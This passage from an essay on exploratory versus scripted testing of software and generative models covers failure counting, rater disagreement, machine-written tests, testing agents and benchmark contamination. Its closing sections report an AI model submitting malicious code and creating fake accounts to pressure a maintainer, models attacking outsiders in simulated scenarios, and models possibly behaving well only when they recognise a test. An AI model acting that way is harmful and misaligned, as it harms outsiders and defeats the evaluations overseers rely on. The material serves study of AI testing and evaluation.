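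Running a fixed script once therefore gives a reasonably good estimate of a model's overall failure rate, but poor evidence that the model handles any particular prompt reliably. If all 1,000 prompts pass, the average failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, yet some individual prompts may still fail often. If the team in the example ran its script twice, it would see about one failure each time, usually from different prompts. A manager who ran the script before and after an update might therefore conclude that the update had fixed one problem and caused another, even if the model's failure rates had not changed.

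An explorer who reports one striking answer has the opposite problem. The answer shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Someone who tries 200 prompts once each, when each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. They may then blame the wording of the prompt that failed, although it is no more likely to fail than the other 199. To estimate that prompt's failure rate, the tester has to run it again and exclude the first answer, because they chose the prompt for that answer.

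Failing to reproduce the answer proves little either. If a model fails on a prompt 10 per cent of the time, five reruns will show no failure 59 per cent of the time. Afzal and colleagues counted only reproducible defects in jEdit, a rule that would exclude many real failures of a generative model.

Random variation also makes it harder to learn from each result, which is the main point of exploring. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request, then complies when the tester rewords it. If both wordings work 30 per cent of the time, this sequence will occur in 21 per cent of such pairs of attempts, even though the new wording is no better. A tester who naturally concludes that the rewording helped may spend half an hour developing an idea based on one lucky answer.

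Failures are harder to count in long conversations because the model's earlier answers vary too. Suppose the headphone shop's chatbot offers a forbidden refund on the third turn, and each turn has a one-half chance of going the same way again. A tester who restores the saved conversation and reruns only the third turn will see the failure half the time, but one who starts from the beginning will see it in one conversation in eight. Both rates are correct, but they measure different things, so a report should state which one it gives.

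### One defect or forty

If forty wordings lead a model to the same forbidden answer, a tester could report one defect or forty. Unlike a text editor, a model has no faulty line of code that would show whether the failures share a cause, and the wordings may have very different failure rates.

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million. With the rewording most likely to produce a harmful answer, it was 28 per cent. A tester who treated the two wordings as the same test would miss this difference, but counting every rewording as a new defect would let the tester raise the total indefinitely by writing more of them.

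Researchers already count failures in different ways. Larsen removed near-duplicates by comparing the letters in the prompts, so two requests with the same meaning but different words could both remain. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published attack success rates usually count the goals an attacker achieved, not the prompts that worked. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes how Microsoft's team separately records the procedure that led to a failure, the weakness that made it possible, and its impact. One attack may exploit several weaknesses, and a weakness may have several impacts.

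The choice of counting rule can change the outcome of a comparison. Suppose an explorer and a scripted tester spend the same number of hours on the shop's chatbot. The explorer's 40 failing prompts all lead to one forbidden answer, a refund for opened headphones. They work in four ways: false claims about earlier promises, emotional pressure, misquoted policy and a switch to another language. The scripted tester's 12 failing prompts lead to six forbidden answers but come from two weaknesses: the chatbot confuses the return period with the guarantee, and it gets dates wrong.

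| What counts as one defect | Explorer | Scripted tester |
|---|---|---|
| A failing prompt | 40 | 12 |
| A forbidden answer | 1 | 6 |
| A weakness | 4 | 2 |

The explorer scores higher under the first and third rules and lower under the second. A manager who wants to know which promises the shop might have to honour should count forbidden answers. A programmer repairing the chatbot will care more about weaknesses. Counting failing prompts is useful mainly if the test prompts are a fair sample of what customers type.

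Weaknesses come closest to what the jEdit researchers called defects, but they are the hardest to identify. Two failures could be counted as one weakness if a single fix removes both. But retraining a model changes many behaviours at once, so this test may merge almost all failures. Microsoft's team attributed illegal content from an image prompt and an automated telephone scam to much the same weakness, insufficient safety training. That may well be true, but counting weaknesses this broadly would make almost any two testers look equally successful.

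### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Recent measurements of agreement between raters vary widely. Researchers usually report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from language models to invented messages about mental health. They had the same instructions and scales, but their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

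Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists scored differently because their priorities differed, not because they were careless. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. An average of their scores would match none of these views, and asking more psychiatrists would not remove the differences.

Other studies found much better agreement. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.77 among clinicians who rated how chatbots responded to suicide risk. They judged specific points, such as whether the chatbot had checked if the user was in danger, which may be easier to agree on than overall quality. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) reports about 0.80 among 17 people who rated the harmfulness of 2,904 answers to adversarial prompts. Van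 Doren and Ford work for Appen, which sells such ratings. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports only 0.24 among a deliberately diverse group who rated 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Agreement seems to depend heavily on what people are judging, what exactly they are asked and who they are.

Model judges, which are language models that rate other models' answers, also disagree with one another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them. When judging whether English answers about violence and similar harms were safe, they gave the same verdict 92 per cent of the time, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.60. For advice and decisions in fields such as finance, they gave the same verdict 74 per cent of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was −0.04. One judge rated most of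 this advice unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give it at all.

Two judges can agree 74 per cent of the time without any shared understanding. If each calls 90 per cent of answers safe at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. Experiments that report only the percentage of matching verdicts can therefore make weak judges look reliable.

The evidence on whether model judges agree with people is also mixed. Across 80 examples, *Chain of Risk* (2026) found a correlation of 0.82 between model judges and people on final answers, slightly above the 0.78 between one person and another. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers to harmful requests, many of which were disguised. Four model judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of those answers.

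These two results conflict less than they seem to, because people in the second study labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. A judge may do well on a normal mixture of answers but badly on doubtful ones, which probing is meant to produce. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers, chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed. After discussing their differences, they still considered 108 of the answers ambiguous or partly harmful. GPT-4o, used as a judge, matched their labels on 103 of the other 132.

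Errors in individual verdicts may not matter much if they average out. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found only moderate agreement between some automatic judges (0.47 and 0.48), yet their overall trends were generally consistent over many answers. Chouldechova and colleagues explain when this reassurance fails. If the true failure rate is *α*, and a judge flags a share *T* of harmful answers and a share *F* of harmless ones, the measured rate will be on average

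*Tα* + *F*(1 − *α*).

Suppose two models both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each. It flags 76 per cent of the first model's harmful answers and 16 per cent of its harmless ones, so the measured failure rate is 46 per cent. It flags 90 per cent of the second model's harmful answers and 30 per cent of its harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. The second model looks worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. The same could happen when comparing testing approaches if explorers' conversations are longer or stranger than scripted ones.

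Repetition makes this problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, 299 runs of a safe prompt have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one alarm, just as if the prompt really failed 1 per cent of the time. Angell and colleagues used the automatic judge that also selected the answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. By that paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful. The percentages printed beside the counts are swapped, but labellers gave the lowest score most often, which supports the counts. Some of the rare harmful answers in the 10,000-run experiment may therefore be false alarms, although the requests and models differed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

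### What remains of a false report

Only one kind of false report, the kind that nobody can understand, means the same thing for generative models as for other software. Whether a report is a duplicate depends on what counts as one defect. In the invented comparison, 39 of the explorer's 40 reports are duplicates if each forbidden answer counts as one defect, 36 if each weakness does, and none if each prompt does.

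Whether a defect is real depends on who judges it and how often they rerun the prompt. Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot gave someone with suicidal thoughts too little direction. A psychiatrist who puts safety first may confirm the report, while a colleague who cares more about keeping the person talking may reject it. A more careful reading would not settle their disagreement. The way "partly harmful" answers are labelled can also change the results. In Larsen's experiment, 24.9 per cent of requests had inconsistent labels when partial compliance had its own label, 17.8 per cent when it counted as compliance and 11.4 per cent when it counted as refusal.

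A written standard, where one exists, solves much of the problem. If the shop's policy excludes opened headphones from refunds, an offer to refund them is wrong whatever the tester thinks. Testers who check prices, dates or legal deadlines can still use "false report" in nearly the same sense as in conventional software testing, but those who judge advice, humour or offensiveness must first agree on whose standard applies.

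### What an experiment would have to measure

Because of these difficulties, several of the software findings can't be assumed to hold for models. Explorers filed fewer false reports on a text editor, but what counts as a false report on a model depends on choices that nobody had to make for the editor. Explorers also found four to six times as many defects per hour, and that ratio does not carry over to models either. They may still have an advantage because writing test cases takes time, but its size depends on how often each group runs its prompts and what counts as one defect.

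Differences in what testers find are also harder to interpret when a model's answers vary. When one tester finds a software defect that another misses, they have probably done or noticed different things, but two testers can type the same prompt into a model and get different answers. If the prompt fails 10 per cent of the time and each tester runs it once, there is an 18 per cent chance that exactly one of them sees a failure and a 1 per cent chance that both do. Adding testers would still reveal more failures, but partly because it adds runs, which a company could get more cheaply by repeating the first tester's prompts.

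The experiment suggested earlier, in which customer-service workers probe the shop's chatbot, could deal with most of this if the researchers also saved every conversation, recorded how many runs each group used and kept the same model version for reruns. They would rerun each reported prompt 300 times in fresh conversations, without counting the original answer. If they wanted to count only failures that occur more than 1 per cent of the time, seven or more bad answers would be good evidence that a prompt qualifies, since a prompt that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time would produce that many in only about 3 per cent of such batches.

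People could not read all these answers, so a model judge would have to grade most of them. The people who sort the failures would check a sample of its verdicts, including some on answers it had passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined only flagged answers, so it can't show how many harmful ones its first judge missed. The researchers would need to check the judge separately on explorers' and scripted testers' conversations, in case it makes more mistakes on one kind.

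The main result would be the number of distinct weaknesses found per hour, including preparation time, counting only those whose failure rate exceeds the chosen limit. The researchers should fix the rule for grouping failures before they see the results, and report the totals by prompt and by forbidden answer. They could repeat the calculation with the strictest and the most lenient rater's verdicts. If explorers led under every rule and with every rater, the choice of rule would hardly matter. If they led only when each rewording counted as a new defect, the experiment would mainly have shown that explorers reword their prompts more often.

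## When programs write or explore the tests

In the jEdit experiments, nearly all of exploratory testing's lead per hour came from the hours that scripted testers spent writing test cases. Language models can now do this writing in minutes. *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models* (Fonseca, Lima and Faria, 2025) describes a system for BMW's phone app, which has more than 170 screens. The system reads a written requirement and the latest code changes, works out which steps a user might take, and writes tests that a computer can run. On 13 real development tasks, it took less than five minutes per feature. Practitioners often estimated that it saved them a full working day per feature.

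### What remains when writing takes minutes

If test cases take almost no effort to write, only the comparison at equal execution time still matters. Exploratory and scripted testing hardly differed on that measure in the replication, so machine-written test cases should remove most of exploratory testing's advantage in efficiency.

This is an inference, because everyone in those experiments ran test cases they had written themselves. It assumes that a model's test cases are as good as a student's and that nobody spends the saved hours checking them. If the students had received finished test cases but needed an hour to check them, scripted testing would have found about 0.95 defects per hour, compared with 1.2 for exploring (average defects divided by average hours). With seven hours of checking, the rate would have been about 0.5. Testers who receive a finished list also miss anything they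 would have learned about the program by writing the test cases themselves.

Computers can write and run tests, and agents can explore. An agent is a model that acts on its own, repeatedly reading a screen or a reply and choosing its next action. When machines do all this, people mainly spend their time reading results, so defects found per hour of human attention becomes a more useful measure than defects found per hour of testing.

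### Tests that treat a defect as correct

A model that writes a test from a program's code may copy the program's mistakes into the expected result. For example, if the model is given the faulty code that adds an extra newline to every saved file, it may set the expected length of colours.txt after the edit to 16 bytes, when the right answer is 15. The test will pass until somebody repairs the defect, and then it will fail.

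Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted small faults in 145 changes that programmers had made to three open-source projects, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could reveal. They then gave a language model the old code and the faulty new code, had it write tests for the change, and ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version.

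| Result on the faulty version | Result on the correct version | What the test does | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.4–4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Treats the fault as correct | 8–17% |
| Same | Same | Says nothing about the fault | The rest |

Even the small share of useful tests overstates what existing tools would keep, because those tools discard any test that fails on the code they receive, including these. The researchers kept them only for the measurement. After several later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 per cent of the misleading tests still passed only on the faulty code. The planted faults were artificial, and the experiment imitated a programmer who accepts every test unread. A careful team should therefore do better, although careful reading takes some of the time that the model saved.

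Expected results seem to be the weak point even when a model writes tests from a description instead of the code. *Nexus* (2025) examined by hand the incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, wrote for seven sets of programming problems. On six of the sets, 80 to 91 per cent of the mistakes were wrong expected results, and the rest were bad inputs. Much stronger models now exist and presumably make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer with little time should probably still check the expected results first.

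Models do much better when someone has already found the defect. Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, compared machine-written tests with existing human ones on 29 real defects in Python programs. The machine-written tests revealed 20 of the defects and the human tests revealed five. But the model had access to the programmers' repairs, whereas people had written their tests before the defect came to light or without reference to it. The researchers expect the advantage to disappear without that access. The result is therefore little evidence that models can find new defects, but it supports using them to write regression tests. A tester who finds, while exploring, that a search-and-replace command damages a file could give the failure and the repair to a model and continue exploring.

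The same experiment shows why coverage is a poor substitute for counting defects. Across a larger set of 52 tasks that included these 29, the model's tests and the human ones ran nearly the same share of the code, 88.5 and 84.8 per cent respectively.

### The cost of reading the results

Before changes go live, Meta examines them with machine-written tests that pass on the current program and fail on the proposed version. A failure may reveal a defect or only a change the programmer made on purpose. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, analysed 22,126 generated tests. Automatic assessors reduced the number of failures that people had to review by about 70 per cent. The team then asked engineers about 41 of the failures, and the engineers confirmed eight as real defects, four of which would have caused serious trouble.

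About four out of five reports that reached an engineer were false, a far larger share than in the jEdit experiments. Engineers took only a few minutes to dismiss a report, so at five minutes each, the 33 unconfirmed reports would have taken them less than three hours. This estimate excludes the work of reviewing failures before anyone contacted an engineer, and the computing needed to write and run thousands of tests that revealed nothing.

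These figures suggest that false reports are tolerable when people can dismiss them quickly. An engineer who made a change yesterday knows whether it was intentional. Deciding whether a chatbot's medical advice is harmful may take much longer, and colleagues may disagree.

### Can an agent explore?

An agent that picks each input based on the last response is exploring in the sense defined earlier, if a program can count as the tester. But agents often judge responses differently from people. A person testing refunds may notice that the chatbot has revealed another customer's address and decide on the spot that this is a problem. Many agents can't do this because their designers decide beforehand what counts as a failure. In a system called AgenTest, for instance, a simulated customer adapts each message to the chatbot's last reply, but the program fixes its criteria before the conversation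 begins. AgenTest thus combines an exploratory choice of inputs with scripted judgment of the answers. Fixing the criteria in advance keeps them from shifting to suit the outcome, but the program will miss any problem they don't cover.

Giving an agent a script doesn't guarantee scripted testing either. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025) warns that an agent may carry out the same written test case differently from one run to the next, depending on how well it navigates the program and how it judges the expected results. This variation is exploration only if earlier results guide it. Because of this variation, a comparison between "scripted" and "exploratory" agents would have to record what the agents actually did.

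### Agents that test ordinary software

*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, an agent that clearly explores as it plays online role-playing games to look for defects. TITAN receives a simplified description of the game, chooses from a short list of sensible actions and observes the result. If 20 actions in a row bring no progress, it reviews what it has tried and makes a new plan. It also remembers which situations it has already seen, so that it can try others.

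The researchers tested TITAN on 20 tasks in two commercial games, using defects from the developers' records. TITAN found 15. Depending on which of the paper's counts is used, three professional testers who were new to the games found three or five, and two other automated methods found between seven and ten each. In one task, the player had to defeat six enemies, but the game sometimes moved on after five. TITAN varied how it fought and reported the mismatch, while the human testers sometimes continued without noticing. About 30 per cent of TITAN's alarms were false.

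The people completed all the tasks but saw only 27 per cent of the possible situations in one game and 41 per cent in the other, compared with 72 and 74 per cent for TITAN. This is not a fair comparison of human and machine exploration, because the people concentrated on finishing the tasks efficiently. The experiment also does not compare exploration with scripted testing. Wang and colleagues considered including scripted tests but thought them impractical to write for tasks with so many possible paths.

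If several human testers find more bugs than one does, several agents might too, provided that they behave differently. In *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM*, Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026) derived nine "personas" from 1,500 records of people testing software. A persona specifies whether the agent works in order or jumps around, whether it concentrates on buttons, text fields or main functions, and what kind of text it types. The researchers gave each agent one task in each of 15 phone apps and ran every task five times, for 20 minutes each. For comparison, they also tested the same agent without a persona.

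Nine agents with different personas together caused clearly more distinct crashes than nine runs of the plain agent. The figures for other defects are harder to interpret because they don't clearly compare equal numbers of agents. The nine personas together found 11, but the plain agent's total of three is listed beside the totals for single personas, which ranged from two to six and averaged 3.4. A persona therefore made an individual agent only slightly better at finding these defects, if at all. The benefit came from combining agents that found different defects. For example, only agents that typed long messages discovered that a long message could hide the Send button.

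This agrees with the finding that combining human testers is worthwhile, and adds that the differences between testers matter. Running the same agent again is like asking the same tester to come back the next day. However, Yu and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may differ in how much they vary their behaviour without being told to.

Agents can also look for defects by reading code, which is closer to reviewing than testing. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on ten models on 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025, and compared the agents' findings with 2,457 defects that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best agent found only 20.8 per cent of those defects, and at most 8.1 per cent of any agent's findings matched one of them.

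Most of the other findings were nevertheless real. A panel of model judges accepted about 85 per cent of a sample, and a person who graded some of the same findings agreed with the panel on 93 per cent of those that neither considered inconclusive. The agents had mostly found different kinds of defects:

| Kind of defect | Share of agents' findings | Share of maintainers' repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
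| No handling for a type of input the program should accept | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Appears only in a particular environment | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| Requires someone to look at the output | 0.7% | 3.8% |

The last two rows come from a separate classification of what exposes a defect. They are consistent with Paina and colleagues' suggestion that the agents mainly read the code, whereas users notice what goes wrong when the program runs. Agents that used the software might find more of the defects that people care about, but the experiment did not test this.

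The share of defects found depended heavily on how the researchers divided the work. An agent asked to search a whole project found less than 1 per cent of the maintainers' defects. The researchers then divided the projects into 740 groups of files and started a new session for each. With two models, this alone raised the share to between 5 and 6 per cent, and adding background information about each project raised it to nearly 8. Test managers do something similar when they give each session its own charter, though the reason may be different. Human testers need direction, while an agent given a whole project may stop after a handful of findings.

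The experiment also shows that searching for defects has become cheaper than checking the results. The agent that found the most defects reported 8,285 findings at a cost of $1,185. A programmer who spent five minutes reading each one would need about 690 hours. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' present pace, more than two-thirds of the agents' valid findings would remain unrepaired for at least ten years.

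### Programs that test models

Results bear more directly on probing when the system under test is a model. *AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these results, from tests of customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Each agent could look up and change customers' records. In one failure, a customer called Alice asked for an extra bag on a booking that belonged to Bob, and the agent added it and charged Bob's card.

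AgenTest collects the rules an agent should follow from the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and a model's general knowledge of the business. This produced 551 specific rules, and people judged 88 per cent of them correct. For each rule, AgenTest sets up a situation in which the rule applies, has a simulated customer talk to the agent, and checks the messages, actions and records. The records alone are not enough, because about 60 per cent of conversations with a violation left no clear sign of it there.

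The researchers counted each broken rule as one defect, however many conversations broke it. AgenTest found 89 defects in agents based on one model and 121 in agents based on another, while three existing methods together found 26 and 49. When limited to 278 runs, the size of a standard set of hand-written tasks, AgenTest found an average of 20.3 and 27.7 defects, compared with five and eight for the hand-written tasks. Counting broken rules may favour AgenTest somewhat because the rules were its own, although every confirmed violation from the other methods matched one of them.

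To find out what produced this lead, Quan and colleagues varied the simulated customer's behaviour for one of the two models:

| Simulated customer | Conversations | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, answers every question | 504 | 6 |
| The same, then awkward in ways chosen at random | 1,512 | 84 |
| The same, then awkward in ways chosen with the help of earlier results | 1,512 | 89 |

The awkward customers might state something false, or agree to a change before hearing the details. They accounted for nearly all the difference in defects found, even allowing for the larger number of conversations. Using earlier results to choose among 67 such strategies added only five defects, which could easily be luck. In this case, a good list of ideas prepared in advance helped far more than learning from one conversation to the next. The table doesn't measure the value of adapting *within*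 a conversation, because all the simulated customers responded to what the agent said.

AgenTest also missed 20 of the 26 defects that the other methods found in the first set of agents, and 25 of the 49 in the second. It had tested every rule that these defects broke without detecting a violation. Most of these failures arose in long conversations with several goals, such as booking a flight and also asking for compensation. AgenTest tests one rule at a time so that it is clear which rule a failure breaks. Testing every pair of rules would be a much larger job, since the three businesses have about 50,000 pairs in total. Somebody has to choose which goals to combine, and a person who knows what customers typically ask for might choose well.

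Two researchers still examined each of AgenTest's 3,024 conversations. For the model in the table, they confirmed 161 of the 195 violations the program reported, and their verdicts matched the program's in 97.6 per cent of conversations. If both figures cover the same conversations, the program missed only about two violations, so a company could probably review only the violations it reports. But the company would need a similar check before trusting the program on another chatbot.

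Other experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how much a program gains by learning from its results. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that varies parts of a prompt and uses an automatic signal of likely errors to decide which variations to try. With the same number of queries, the method found no more confirmed failures than choosing variations at random.

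Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, simulated a system that answered science questions well except in part of chemistry. They compared fixed sampling plans with a program that updated its choice of questions after every graded answer. The adaptive program detected the weakness more often, and the faulty system frequently passed under the fixed plans. The results were similar for a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as their housing, from 81 clinical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories, and the adaptive program learned to concentrate on the worst ones.

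Feedback probably helps most when failures cluster, because one wrong answer about chemistry, for example, is then a sign that others are likely. AgenTest tested every rule in each round, so its memory could affect only how it tested them, which left less to gain from feedback.

Adaptive testing has a statistical drawback, however. A tester who looks for trouble and stops when the results look bad enough can make a sound system seem faulty. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose a system should be right at least 83 per cent of the time in every sizeable category, and the tester bets that in some category it is right only 63 per cent of the time. The tester starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by

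(1 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.83) ≈ 2.18,

and each right answer multiplies it by 0.63 / 0.83 ≈ 0.76. If the system meets the standard, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. This holds whatever the tester chooses to examine next and whenever the tester stops. Six wrong answers out of twelve would bring the stake to just over 20, enough to conclude that the system falls short. A stake that stays low doesn't prove that the system is sound, because the tester may have looked in the wrong places.

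Knowing where to look for failures can matter more than adapting the tests to earlier results. On the clinical notes, the only method that beat the best adaptive one was a fixed plan that drew its cases from categories already known to be weak.

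## Models that have learned or can recognise the tests

A team that reruns a script after an update assumes that a pass means the same thing both times. This is usually safe for a text editor, which keeps no memory of earlier tests and saves a file the same way whether or not it is being tested. Ordinary software does sometimes behave better under test, but only because somebody programmed it to. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, lowered their emissions when their software detected an emissions check. A generative model can learn the answers to a test during training without anyone intending it, and it may behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

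### Three ways a fixed test loses value

Repeating the same tests finds fewer new defects, even in ordinary software. The software testing author Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox, because spraying the same pesticide again does little to the insects that survived it the first time. In the jEdit replication, the average student's test cases revealed about six of the roughly 24 known defects in the functions they covered. If programmers had repaired those six, the same test cases would have revealed few or no new defects, although about 18 remained.

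In this case the editor would really have improved, and the test cases would still be useful as regression tests. Training on test material does more damage, because a model may then pass without having the general behaviour that the test is meant to check. A model that recognises tests causes a different problem, since it may be capable of the right behaviour but show it only when a situation resembles a test.

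| Why the test loses value | What a pass still shows | Whether new tests help |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers have repaired the defects it can find | The tested behaviour works | Yes |
| The model has trained on it | The model can handle these inputs, but perhaps not similar ones | Yes, until they too end up in training data |
| The model recognises it | The model behaves well in situations that look like tests | Only if the new tests look like real use |

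### Problems that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of each problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

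Engineers examined 138 of the problems, all of which an older OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 82 of them (59.4 per cent), they found flaws that made a passing solution extremely difficult or impossible. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct suggestion that the option might have been added around version 4.1 of the software.

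If memory explains all 31 successes, it raised GPT-5.2's score by about six percentage points. The best published score had risen by the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. The estimate of memory's effect is rough, because the model may have guessed some of the 31, and memory may also have helped with easier problems.

OpenAI then used an exploratory method to search for memorised material. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could adapt its approach to their answers. For some problems, each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one repair with the correct line numbers. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, another model checked the clearest cases for such leaks. OpenAI published examples but no figure for the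 share of the 500 problems affected.

Precautions during a test can stop a model from looking up a solution, but not from using one it saw in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research organisation blocks network access and deletes each project's later history when it runs the benchmark, so that models can't look up the human solution.

Prompts that test for harmful answers can leak in the same way. Suppose the headphone shop sends its supplier every prompt that led to a forbidden refund, and the supplier trains the next version on them. That version may refuse refunds requested in those words but still grant them when the request is worded differently. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, so passing a test with familiar wording may be weak evidence of how the model will respond to other wordings.

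### Tests that models recognise

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took part in a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but AISI (2026) calls it a serious incident.

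In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in simulated exercises based on 100 written scenarios. Each scenario gave the tested model a permitted target. Another model played the surrounding systems and improvised their responses, so the scenarios worked rather like charters.

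Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5, two newer Anthropic models. But the newer models' written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether a model keeps to its intended goals and limits) much more often than that of Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

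A simple calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose no model attacks when it suspects a test, and Mythos 5.1 is otherwise as willing to attack as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 then attacked in about 61 per cent of the runs in which it had no suspicion (0.60 / 0.98). To bring the rate down to 0.3 per cent, Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in

1 − 0.003 / 0.61 ≈ 99.5 per cent

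of runs. If suspicion was less common than that, something else must account for part of the improvement. Counting suspicions in the written reasoning can't settle the matter, because a model may recognise a test without writing so.

Experiments that alter a model's internal activity provide more direct evidence. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) cite several in *EvalDetectBench* in which strengthening or weakening the signals linked to recognising a test changed how safely a model behaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

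Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 32 per cent of the simulated runs, but in 89 per cent it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might not have attacked the outsiders if it had treated them as real people.

Models also mistake real situations for tests. During the July incident, Mythos 5 wrongly described the maintainer as simulated. When the investigators later asked whether he was real, 90 per cent of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that he was not, although many human programmers keep one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model said that nothing was real. This seems right, since a model that excuses an attack in this way during a test may do the same outside one.

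### Whether exploring avoids the problem

Exploratory testing largely avoids memorisation. A tester who makes up a question in response to the chatbot's last answer is unlikely to ask one that the model has seen word for word. That protection ends once somebody publishes the conversation or trains a model on it, but by then the tester has moved on to other questions.

Recognition is harder to avoid, because a new question can still look like part of a test. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them about the source of each. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

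The collection included conversations run by Petri, a program in which one model improvises a scenario and adapts it to another's responses. Järviniemi and colleagues also used Petri. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) measured recognition of ordinary traffic and benchmarks. The Petri figures in the table are averages over the questions that Li and colleagues asked each model.

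| Material | Model judging it | Share of verdicts that it was a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | GPT-5.2 | 5.4% |
| Real conversations with a newly generated last reply | GPT-5.2 | 5.1% |
| Benchmarks such as SWE-bench | GPT-5.2 | Almost 100% |
| Improvised Petri conversations | GPT-5.4 | 62% |
| Improvised Petri conversations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% |
| Improvised Petri conversations | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% |

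Petri's conversations were the hardest to recognise of the 13 kinds of test for which Li and colleagues give detailed results, while all three models identified two of the fixed benchmarks every time. Adapting to a model's answers therefore seems to make a test somewhat harder to recognise, but the models still identified most of the improvised conversations as tests. The two studies asked different questions, so small differences between their figures mean little.

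These rates also measure how often models recognise a test when asked, which may be far more often than they notice one unprompted. When asked directly, Mythos 5 identified the simulated exercises as alignment tests in 45 per cent of its answers, but it raised the idea itself in 2 per cent of runs.

None of these figures is specific to people who explore by hand. Li and colleagues included 20 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model, but classed these as real use and gave no separate rate for them. That choice is understandable, because real customers can be hostile too, so an angry message alone is poor evidence of a test.

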